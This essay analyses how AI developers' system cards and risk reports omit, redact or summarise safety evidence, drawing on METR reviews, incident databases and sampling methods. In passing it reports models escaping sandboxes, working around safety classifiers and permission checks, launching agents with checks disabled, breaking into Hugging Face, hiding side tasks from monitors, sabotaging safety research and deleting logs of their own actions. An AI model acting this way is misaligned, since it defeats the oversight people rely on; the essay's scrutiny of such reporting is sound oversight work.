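Even a well-documented test covers only the subject that the developer chose. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 reports that developers issued at release with 183 later sources, mostly from outsiders, and scored each for its coverage of seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label and moderate data. Developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and had declined over time on bias and environmental impact.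 Outsiders covered bias, harmful content and uneven performance more broadly and rigorously.

The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Reuel and colleagues found outside studies by searching for each of the seven subjects, so almost any study they found would cover at least one. They included a developer's report because it described a model, whether or not it covered any of them. Outsiders can't fill every gap, since only the developer knows where its data came from, what training cost or who moderated the content. In interviews, developers said such disclosures get low priority unless they help sell the product or satisfy a regulator.

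Harms that depend on how people use a system are even harder to find in cards. Rao and colleagues compared their 2,863 risks with 967 that researchers had proposed and with 869 cases in the AI Incident Database. Developers concentrated on bias, safety faults and technical limitations, while researchers paid more attention to governance and effects on society. Both groups said little about malicious use and misinformation, which made up the largest share of incidents. Rao and colleagues suggest that developers and researchers struggle to predict what users will do.

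That explanation is plausible, but both of the records being compared are missing a lot of material. Incident databases tend to include clear events, such as fraud with a fake video. The catalogue counts each distinct risk once, so a danger that thousands of developers describe in the same words carries no more weight than one that a single developer mentions.

### Results with and without safeguards

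Suppose two models each help with about 1% of harmful requests. The first rarely helps even when its developer removes all the safeguards. The second would help with 90% of harmful requests, but a filter blocks 99% of those answers. If someone gets around the filter, the first model will still be fairly safe and the second will not. A system card that reports only the 1% makes the two models look the same, while reporting only the 90% makes the second look far more dangerous than it is in ordinary use.

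In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should publish results both with and without safeguards. Their review of older models found that OpenAI reported both for o1, Anthropic reported only results without safeguards for Claude 3.5, and Google reported only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5. Readers could not use those figures to decide which model was riskiest.

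They then tested four models themselves. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured the models' knowledge with chemistry questions harmless enough for them to answer. To test the safeguards, they rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make.

| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
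| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | under 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 look equally dangerous if judged only by their knowledge, although GPT-4o complied at least three times as often. Compliance alone makes o1 look about as safe as Gemini 1.5 Pro, but o1 would give much better-informed help to anyone who got past its safeguards. Bowen and colleagues call the exercise a demonstration rather than a formal safety test, and all four models are now old.

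The same distinction affects current cards. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. Standing safety instructions improved the results on claude.ai, the company's chat service. Both findings matter because a business that builds a product on the model may not include those instructions.

Comparisons between models can mix results with and without safeguards. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. In its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the older GPT-5.6 Sol did this 48% of the time "without production safeguards", and Astra 0%. It is unclear from OpenAI's wording whether Astra had its safeguards on. If it did, some of the improvement could come from the safeguards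 rather than the model.

### An episode without a rate

System cards often describe striking episodes as well as scores. While testing Mythos 5.1, an Anthropic partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the isolated environment where it was working, and read files outside it. Anthropic rates the incident as low severity and says it included the episode for transparency. The card's executive summary doesn't include the number of tests the partner ran.

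If the partner ran 50 similar tests, one escape is a rate of 2%, or about 20,000 escapes in a million similar tasks. If the partner ran 50,000, the rate is about 20 in a million. Readers may imagine the higher figure if the story alarms them, or the lower one if the words "low severity" reassure them. The severity rating describes the harm in a single case, so readers can't use it to work out how often escapes happen.

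A rate can also mislead if it is measured over small units of work. During Anthropic's internal use, Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very rarely started helper agents with the checks turned off. Monitoring detected such behaviour in fewer than 0.01% of completions. If a completion is one response and a long task takes 500 of them, nearly 5% of long tasks could include at least one such action. The share would be much lower if the actions were concentrated in a few tasks, but it could exceed 5% if the monitor missed some.

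A reported rate of zero also needs the number of runs, because 50 clean runs are still consistent with a true rate of up to about 7%. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It also clarified how the test related to the model's training, which matters because a model that has practised on similar cases may pass the test and still fail in different situations.

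The choice of test questions affects the failure rate even when the count is large. OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on challenging requests taken from real use and from red teams. Failure rates on such requests will be higher than in ordinary conversation. Also, if staff collect requests on which the old model failed, a new model that is equally safe but fails on different requests will appear safer. OpenAI doesn't describe in its announcement how it picked the requests, so it is unclear whether this happened with Astra.

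Quoting a single opinion can also distort the picture of risk. Two of the chemistry experts who tested Mythos 5.1 considered its help comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist. A third scored it 0 out of 4, meaning it offered nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search. Anthropic reported all three opinions, but quoting only one of them would have given a very different impression.

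### Inconclusive results and reassuring summaries

When a test gives no clear answer, the developer has to decide how to classify the result. Anthropic tested whether its model could run a campaign to manipulate public opinion. The helpful-only version scored in the range the company associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to show differences between strong models and its targets were simulated people.

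These criticisms of the test are fair, but an inconclusive result is still some evidence. A reader who counted only the thresholds that a model had definitely crossed would treat this result like a clear pass. Anthropic was more cautious about the threshold for known biological weapons. It applied the corresponding safeguards even though it could not say with full confidence that Mythos 5.1 had crossed that threshold.

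Summaries can also hide results that the card reports. When it launched Mythos 5, Anthropic described the model's level of misaligned behaviour as "low" and similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, points to a result in the card from the UK's AI Security Institute, which found Mythos 5 about seven times as likely as older models to compromise safety research tasks. The model had also become worse at resisting prompt injection and at handling conversations about self-harm.

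Simula's researchers consider this the clearest sign that Anthropic presented the model as better than the evidence showed. They may be right about the emphasis, but one behaviour can increase sevenfold while the overall level stays low. An increase from 0.1% to 0.7% would barely change an average across many behaviours, whereas an increase from 10% to 70% would be hard to describe as low. Simula's published summary gives the ratio without the underlying rates, so its readers can't tell how serious the change was either.

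Simula found similar declines in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5 and considers the problem industry-wide. It also found that outsiders can't reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest results, because those results depend on private test software or very large amounts of computing power. Still, Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI and Google about how its models compare with competitors' and about test material in its training data, although it had stopped giving some details about that material.

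### Why developers leave results out

Publishing some details could help someone cause harm or spoil a test. Claude Opus 4's report described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons but printed none of them. If it had printed them all, future models might have learned the answers. Reed and colleagues argue that one example, with the dangerous parts removed, would tell readers a lot and keep most of the benefits of secrecy.

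The danger of publishing details doesn't explain every omission from system cards. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) discusses a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon with help from Opus 4. People with only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic set the threshold for significant additional risk at five times that score, or 125%. The figures may make sense if scores can exceed 100%, but the system card didn't give the possible range, even though this information would be of little use to a terrorist. Ho and Berg also found nothing published by four of the eight developers they examined about whether they had tested for biological risks.

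Fear of lawsuits is another plausible reason. Ho and Berg also point out that a developer that finds a dangerous ability may have to add safeguards that delay the product's release or make it more annoying to use, which gives the developer a commercial incentive to test less thoroughly or report less. They still conclude that Anthropic was largely justified in adding stronger protections to Opus 4, even though the published tests were not strong evidence that the model could help an amateur build a weapon.

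Developers do publish some results that make them look bad. In the September card, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", and reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. It also described the model's skill at completing secret side tasks as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) highlighted a similar admission about Astra in a headline calling the model "better at hiding".

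Some of these admissions, such as the warning about Mythos Preview, may also work as advertising. The finding that Mythos 5.1 handled some harmful requests worse than its predecessors does not, so it is better evidence that Anthropic doesn't simply suppress bad news. It is weaker evidence that the card is complete, because a developer could still leave out moderately bad results, as the sellers do in Schantl and Wagenhofer's model.

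## Redaction: what outside reviewers see and what the public sees

Readers of a system card usually can't tell what the developer left out, but outside reviewers sometimes can. Anthropic has given METR, an independent evaluation organisation, full versions of several risk reports that it published with passages removed. In its published reviews, METR usually says how much the removed material affected its judgement. Few other sources let outsiders compare the public record with a fuller one.

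### Five missing passages

In one of these reports, Anthropic assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage, meaning that it would take harmful actions on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR the full text of the report, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026). The public version of Anthropic's report had five redactions, each marked with a footnote.

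For each redaction, METR considered what kind of material Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reason was sound, whether Anthropic had fairly balanced its own interests against the public's, and whether the passage affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. Anthropic had labelled four passages as intellectual property and one as a matter of public safety. METR had minor objections to two of the labels, but thought that publishing any of the five passages would have harmed Anthropic without telling the public much about the risk. Part of one passage could have been published with little harm. The redacted text did not greatly influence METR's conclusions.

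Redactions made equally little difference in some of METR's other work. METR removed details of an "assurance checklist" and some longer extracts of the model's reasoning from its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. Sato, replying to a reader on METR's behalf, wrote that these removals did not affect METR's conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, includes a similar statement but allows for exceptions noted in the text.

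A marked redaction at least shows readers that something is missing. Anthropic also gave METR information about Opus 4.6 that was in neither version of the sabotage report, and METR did not assess whether the company should have included it. Some of it was reassuring. METR had a significant objection about whether the model's training tasks rewarded it for seeking power, but downgraded it to minor after Anthropic described further checks. Anthropic also disclosed that its automated scan had failed to run on 4% of those tasks, but that staff had looked at the unscanned tasks and found nothing that seemed worse.

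Other private information was more worrying. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to have dangerous goals partly because it was similar to Opus 4.5. After METR learned how the training had changed and saw the results of its own tests, it thought the two models might be too different for that argument to be strong.

A third disclosure concerned Anthropic's published report that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at secretly completing side tasks. Anthropic told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. The published result had therefore probably made the model look more dangerous than it was. METR became slightly less worried about this ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected faults in Anthropic's other experiments.

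A summary can also distort evidence without any redaction. METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report on whether Opus 4.6 could automate research. Part of the evidence was a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", presumably the reassuring answer. METR agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field since its release. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the report.

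### The October review of misalignment

Missing evidence mattered more in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In a review for METR in October, Jurkovic and colleagues examined the report's section on misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July, but they based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, rather than on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

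This kind of agreement soon becomes outdated. If a model is safe because it can't do much damage, the next model may not be, and readers then need to know how good its safeguards are.

Anthropic's internal version of the report contained examples of its monitoring that the public version left out. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They could tell readers this but not how much weaker it was, which could matter. If, for example, readers believed that monitoring caught 95% of harmful actions when it caught 80%, four times as many would get past it as they expected.

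The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight. They relied solely on the internal report, so they could not have found any monitoring failure that Anthropic had left out of both the internal and public versions.

Anthropic had the right to redact METR's review or veto its publication, and did neither. METR made minor changes after receiving the company's comments but did not alter any conclusions. The published criticism is severe enough to suggest that Anthropic does not use its veto simply to avoid embarrassment.

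### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Another section of the August report covers how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. If models help build better models, dangerous abilities could arrive sooner than regulators or safety staff expect. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what the report's public and private versions said about this speedup.

In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that it seemed "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

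The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's best guess but misleading, because "less than two" covers everything from a slight improvement to 1.97. A reader who took it to mean 1.5 would think that a year of research now achieved what used to take 18 months, when the indicator implied nearly 24. Anthropic did tell the public that it was unsure. Benzinga (2026) reported at the time that the company had lowered its confidence in the claim because its most concrete tests were no longer registering improvements. But readers could not tell how close to two the estimate was.

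In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers learned this 113 days after 15 July. If Anthropic was improving its models at twice the old rate during those 113 days, it could have made as much progress as would previously have taken more than seven months.

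### Most of the best evidence

On the same day, METR published a longer study of the acceleration, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks on the study and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). They saw test scores for unreleased models and data on training, computing power and staffing. They did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could decline individual requests for information.

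Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They attributed roughly 80% of the increase to AI assistance but were very uncertain about that figure. The main published evidence is an index that combines the models' scores on many tests, and the estimate depends heavily on the choice of models and assumptions.

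| Evidence | Pace of improvement compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Test index without the newest internal models | About 1.7 times |
| Test index with the newest internal models | About 1.9 times |
| Test index with other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other laboratories' models | 1.4 times |
| All the evidence METR saw, including redacted material | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team |

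The first row comes from *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which explains why the internal models matter. Someone who looked only at released models could argue that Anthropic had made a single jump with Mythos and otherwise progressed at its usual rate. The scores of later, unreleased models make a lasting acceleration seem more likely. Keeping a model internal can therefore hide a trend even if every published score is accurate.

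METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz notes that the redactions covered the analysis of bottlenecks, the obstacles that might stop research from speeding up further. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would do so within the next year, but readers can't check how it ruled out the main candidates. According to Brinsa, METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

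These redactions probably mattered more than those in the sabotage report. A company can often discuss whether its model might sabotage something without revealing how it trains models, but data showing how fast its research is improving, and why, would also help a competitor catch up. The more a technique speeds up research, the more reason the company has to hide it, so a rule that protects trade secrets will tend to remove the strongest evidence of acceleration. In statistical terms, such evidence is missing not at random, even if the people applying the rule never consider how the result will look.

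### Is ambiguous evidence more likely to disappear?

METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. This raises the possibility that companies withhold ambiguous evidence more often than clear evidence.

Companies might have reason to redact ambiguous findings. An ambiguous figure is easy to quote out of context, and a lawyer or press officer may see little benefit in publishing something that even the researchers can't agree on. Companies could also withhold ambiguous material for unrelated reasons. Internal training data are commercially valuable, and they are hard to interpret because nobody produced them to answer questions about risk. A standard test score is clearer and reveals less about how the company works, because the test's designers wanted outsiders to understand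 it.

The November assessment doesn't settle whether ambiguous evidence is more likely to be redacted. Anthropic gave commercial sensitivity, not ambiguity, as its reason for the redactions, and METR published some very ambiguous evidence, including the estimates that range from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. If reviewers regularly published such tables and graded how clear each item was, outsiders could test whether unclear items are withheld more often.

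Redaction could remove important evidence even if no single item would have changed anyone's mind. Suppose a reviewer who starts at a 50% probability of high risk sees ten independent pieces of evidence, each only 1.2 times as likely if the risk is high as if it is low. Any one of them would raise that probability to about 55%. All ten together would multiply the odds by 6.2 and raise it to 86%. A company that redacted each piece because it proved little by itself would have removed a strong case for high risk. Real pieces of evidence often share a source, which would make their combined effect smaller.

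Redaction may also make the remaining evidence look too weak to support the conclusion. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that its full case is stronger than the part it is allowed to publish. That may be right, but a reader who distrusts METR could just as easily suspect that the hidden evidence is no better than the published evidence.

### Who controls publication

METR had negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had used its redaction rights, and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. Unlike the customers in Dye's case, readers of the November assessment know that evidence was withheld, that it matters, and roughly what METR made of it. But they can't conclude that it must be damaging, because Anthropic would also have a commercial reason to withhold harmless data.

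Such rights are recent and depend on each contract. Researchers who compared the safety frameworks of 12 AI developers in December 2025 found that none had committed to letting outsiders publish their findings without interference. The terms improved somewhat in late 2026. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto the team's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

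In November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Removing the veto matters because a veto can distort the record even if the company rarely uses it. Suppose a reviewer agrees with eight of a company's ten risk reports, and the company blocks one of the two critical reviews. Readers would see eight of nine reviews agreeing with the company and have no reason to suspect that a tenth existed. METR has agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in each of its 2026 reviews of the company's risk reports. Nothing suggests that Anthropic blocked a less favourable review, but when a company has a veto, the absence of such a review is weak evidence that none was written.

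A right to redact is less drastic, but its effect depends on how narrow it is. For the November assessment, which began in August, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and that covers almost everything an outside reviewer is there to find.

Anthropic says the new arrangement is meant to close the gap between what it knows about its systems and what evaluators know. Closing that gap would not necessarily help the public, because evaluators who see more secret material will have more that they can't publish. Evaluators can still improve the public record indirectly. For example, Anthropic found its fourth break-in while preparing transcripts for METR.

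### Which way the omissions point

In the two cases where missing material clearly affected the picture of risk, the public version was more reassuring than the private one. Monitoring looked stronger than it was, and the acceleration of research looked smaller.

Both examples, however, come from the August 2026 risk report. In the sabotage review, the redactions barely mattered, and the unpublished information about secret side tasks made Opus 4.6 look less dangerous. Nearly all the evidence comes from one reviewer working with one company. METR's job is to look for risks, so it may be more likely to mention withheld evidence when it is alarming than when it is reassuring. Developers that let no reviewer see their internal reports provide no basis for comparison, and their omissions could be larger.

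A reader of Anthropic's next risk report could reasonably assume from this that the monitoring is somewhat weaker than described, but could only guess how much weaker.

### What redaction protects

Anthropic says it withholds some safety information because it could help malicious actors, and some because it is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. The second reason is partly about safety too, because if faster AI development is dangerous, publishing methods that would help every laboratory speed up could increase the danger that METR was asked to measure. But withholding these methods also protects the company's lead, and outsiders can't tell from a blacked-out passage which purpose the redaction served.

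Redaction can also be a condition of access. A developer that expected its training data to be published would probably not let reviewers see it. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions in the November assessment but accepts them if they were necessary to get the report.

The case for publishing more is that readers can't otherwise judge the reviewers. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outsiders should have to trust evaluators' honesty, but not their judgement on hard scientific questions. If evaluators publish only verdicts, nobody can tell a careful reviewer from a lenient one, which makes it easier for companies to hire the lenient one. Cotra also notes that competitors mostly learn about each other's safety methods from public documents, because private exchanges are legally and socially difficult. Too much secrecy could therefore slow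 the spread of good safeguards as well as dangerous techniques.

Cotra, who works at METR, accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. METR's report on its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in included an appendix on methods but not the prompts or code. Even so, Cotra believes a careful reader's interpretation of it would be "about as good as mine". Readers of the November assessment are much less able to interpret it for themselves.

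One compromise is to show the full evidence to a few people who are accountable to the public. Mowshowitz suggests the US Congress should see all of it. In Britain, the House of Commons committee that covers business and science asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment on 27 November. On 4 December, White refused on Anthropic's behalf in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), because the material was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

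The committee's chair replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), writing that the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI developers put competition ahead of public safety. This seems too harsh as a response to redaction in general, since a public copy could help other laboratories go faster. But Byrne also argued more narrowly that a reason not to publish material is not a reason to refuse to show it to a committee in confidence. Anthropic's letter doesn't address that option. The company could reply that every additional reader makes a leak more likely, though it has already accepted that risk for METR's staff. Byrne asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

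## Methods for correcting the bias

Showing a company's record to a parliamentary committee helps only if the record is complete. Many failures are lost long before a lawyer could redact them, because a tester never wrote them down or a reviewer closed the report. The simplest remedy is to keep uncertain findings in the record.

### A lower tier for uncertain findings

A programme can keep a high threshold for the findings it pays for and still log the rest in a lower tier, somewhat like the $50 bounties at DEF CON. Each entry would need a description of the failure, the system version, and the number of attempts and failures.

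Suppose ten people each run the hypothetical office assistant twenty times and each see one leak. A single report gives a plausible range of 0.1–25% for the true leak rate. Pooling all ten reports gives 10 leaks in 200 runs, which narrows the range to about 2.4–9%. Together the reports would be good evidence, even though none of them would pass a reproducibility test.

This works only if testers also log the runs with no leak. Suppose the true rate is 0.5% and many testers run the task twenty times each. About nine in ten of them will see no leak. If only the testers who saw a leak submitted their results, the pooled rate would be about 5%, ten times the true rate. A tier built from volunteers' complaints would therefore exaggerate rare failures. Software that logs every run, as the DEF CON organisers' software did, avoids this problem.

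Logs can also have gaps. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, points out that protection against tampering shows that nobody altered a log but doesn't show that the log is complete. Ordinary monitoring software loses records, and earlier research found that agents sometimes deleted records of their own actions, on request or because doing so raised their reward.

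A lower tier would also attract the kind of junk that swamped curl and Google, so its totals would mean little unless someone checked a random sample of the entries. Logs of real conversations are private, but a company can publish the number of attempts and failures without publishing any prompts, which would meet many of the objections to disclosure.

### What reporting standards require

Developers could also follow a common standard for describing their tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out the 28 criteria that Reed and colleagues used to assess three system cards. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a template for describing who audited a system and under what conditions. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a website that gathers published test results and shows which details are missing.

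| Standard | Unclear results | Missing or withheld material | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | State which scores would show that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and whether the developer chose them in advance; describe notable disagreements | Show sensitive details to an independent body, which adds a statement to the report | A few sentences for many of the criteria, with a three-page template |
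| Audit Cards | State the assumptions and limitations behind the conclusions | Describe the auditors' access, resources and conflicts of interest; redaction is acceptable | Auditors' time, which may already be short |
| Evaluation Cards | Warn readers when reported scores for the same test differ by more than 5% | List the empty fields, with no grade or penalty | Little for testers, because software fills in most fields from existing sources |

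STREAM covers inconclusive results most thoroughly. In one of its example answers, a score below 60% is strong evidence that an ability is absent, while a higher score is only weak evidence that it is present and means more tests are needed. A developer that had published such a rule in advance could not easily treat an inconclusive score as a pass.

A developer could follow STREAM closely and still leave out a whole test, because the criteria apply only to the tests a report describes. Evaluation Cards have a similar limit because they draw on published results. The usual remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before they run a test, so readers can notice if the result never appears. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues credited it with much of the improvement in antidepressant trials. Evaluation Cards have a field for a link to such a plan, but it was empty for all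 635 tests in the collection.

Compliance with the rest is poor too. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on leading AI systems against each part of their template, on a scale from 0 to 2, and the average was 0.86. The reports scored lowest on the auditors' access and resources (0.35) and on how companies chose and paid the auditors (0.15). These scores measure only openness, so a report could earn full marks by explaining why nobody had reviewed it. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of results in their collection lacked at least one setting that another tester would need to repeat the test. Where developers and outsiders both reported on the same model and test, the outsiders supplied about 17% of the basic settings and the developers supplied none.

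*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the AAIMES Network of government testing institutes, recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, for example, its score on similar questions could plausibly be from 74% to 89%, so it may be no worse than a model that answered 87. The network also suggests different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for developers, which would support Byrne's request for a confidential copy of METR's assessment. The advice doesn't cover inconclusive tests or tests that the evaluator decided not to report.

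### Random samples of ordinary use

Even a perfect report on a developer's tests would omit failures that nobody tested for. A developer can look for these by reviewing a random sample of real conversations. Because it knows each conversation's chance of selection, it can estimate the total number of failures by weighting each one it finds by the inverse of that chance.

Suppose a system has a million conversations and a classifier marks 10,000 of them as high-risk. Reviewers read 1,000 from each group and find 100 failures among the high-risk conversations and one among the others. That is 101 failures in 2,000 conversations, or about 5%. But each high-risk conversation in the sample represents 10 conversations, and each of the others represents 990. The estimated total is therefore (100 × 10) + (1 × 990) = 1,990 failures, a rate of about 0.2%. About half of these are in the group the classifier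 did not mark, but that part of the estimate is very uncertain because it rests on a single conversation.

Pinterest has used a version of this method every day for over a year to measure how many views go to content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that the results correlate only weakly with confirmed user reports. Pinterest measured posts rather than AI failures, but the weak correlation is a reason to distrust any risk estimate based on complaints.

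Pinterest cut the cost of labelling by more than 90% by using a language model instead of people. The main danger is false alarms, which can outnumber real violations when violations are rare. The method fixes the problem of detection, but Pinterest keeps the actual rates confidential.

Researchers can also use random samples to check an automated search. For *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of 20,000 conversations with a mental health chatbot, clinicians read 600 chosen at random without knowing which ones the automated systems had flagged. If such a sample contains no missed cases, the true rate is probably below 3 in 600, or 0.5%, so the full set could still contain up to 100. Clinicians who read single conversations would probably also overlook a dependence that builds up over hundreds of them. To measure that, a developer would have to sample users and follow them for months, which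 would cost more and raise harder questions about consent.

### Harm, exposure and reporting

Outsiders can't sample a company's logs, so they have to combine public figures. Mengesha and colleagues' method separates the amount of harm from exposure (the number of times harm could occur) and treats incident counts only as a minimum. In their self-harm case, exposure is the number of conversations in which people in the United States sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and harm is the number of those in which the chatbot responded harmfully.

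| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times as many |
| Relevant conversations (estimate) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Conversations with harmful responses (estimate) | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Share of relevant conversations with harmful responses | 60% | 33% | Down by almost half |

Someone with only the database would conclude that the problem had grown sixfold. According to the estimates, the total grew by about two-thirds while each relevant conversation became safer. A health service planning for demand needs the total, and a parent deciding whether chatbots have improved needs the rate per conversation.

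Dividing the 12 entries by the 4 million conversations does not give an inclusion probability, because one entry may cover a single person or thousands, while the estimates are counts of conversations.

The estimates depend heavily on one company's data. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied this percentage to American users of all the main chatbots in both years. They then used OpenAI's comparison of its own models to estimate the share of harmful responses at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

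An error in the number of users would change both the total harm and the exposure, so it would have little effect on the rate. The fall from 60% to 33% therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI's comparison. If OpenAI chose a flattering comparison, the correction would itself contain reporting bias. OpenAI also used "challenging" conversations, so 60% may be too high for typical ones. OpenAI's share of chatbot users fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years, which makes it riskier to apply its figures to users of other chatbots. Companion chatbots, which are popular with teenagers, may behave quite differently.

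Annual totals can hide a reversal within the year. The total number of harmful conversations is higher for 2025 than for 2024, but applying the same assumptions month by month shows the number reaching about 630,000 in July 2025 and then falling to about 130,000 in December, roughly the level of January 2024.

With rough allowances for error, Mengesha and colleagues' model gives a 59% chance that exposure rose while harm per conversation fell, a 10% chance that the risk per conversation rose, and a 32% chance that the trend is too unclear to classify. They declined to classify trends in cyberattacks and deepfake scams, partly because failed attacks go unreported. They also recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. This seems right, since a made-up figure would probably do more harm than admitting the gap.

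### Estimating what nobody recorded

Capture-recapture is a method for estimating the size of a population from two incomplete lists. Ecologists use it to count animals, but it can also count faults. Suppose one reviewer finds 40 faults in an AI system, a second finds 30, and 20 faults are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's faults. If that reviewer was equally likely to find any other fault, the 30 must be about half of all the faults:

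estimated total = (40 × 30) / 20 = 60

The reviewers found 50 different faults between them, so about 10 remain.

The capture-recapture method assumes that a fault's chance of being on one reviewer's list doesn't depend on whether it is on the other's. This is doubtful for AI failures, because some are obvious to everyone. Suppose a system has 50 obvious faults and 50 obscure ones, and each reviewer finds 80% of the obvious faults and 10% of the obscure ones. Each will find about 45, with 32 or 33 in common, and the formula will give a total of about 62 instead of 100. Most of the faults that both reviewers miss will be obscure.

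When reviewers specialise, their lists may hardly overlap, and the formula will then overestimate the total rather than underestimate it. According to *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026), bug bounties, hired attackers and a company's own engineers each tend to find certain kinds of vulnerability.

Two lists may also be less independent than they look. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) reports dropping a plan to estimate missing aviation accidents by comparing its collection with two global lists. The collection had already absorbed both lists, so the overlap would have shown only how the software combined files. AI incident databases have a milder form of this problem because they rely on much of the same news coverage.

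Theodoro tested how badly the method can fail when its assumptions are wrong. An AI agent worked through queues of office tasks while three records captured its actions: its own log, the log of a gateway that its commands passed through, and a comparison of the files and data before and after. Theodoro knew the true number of actions, then deleted log entries at random and used the overlap between the three records to estimate the total, with a 95% confidence interval.

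When losses were equal for all actions, about 95% of the intervals contained the true number, as they should. Theodoro then raised the losses for actions that the before-and-after comparison could not detect, such as changes the agent later reversed.

| Extra losses for the hidden actions | Intervals that contained the true number |
|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| A tenth higher | 65% |
| A fifth higher | 19% |
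| Two-fifths higher | 52% |
| Four-fifths higher | 91% |

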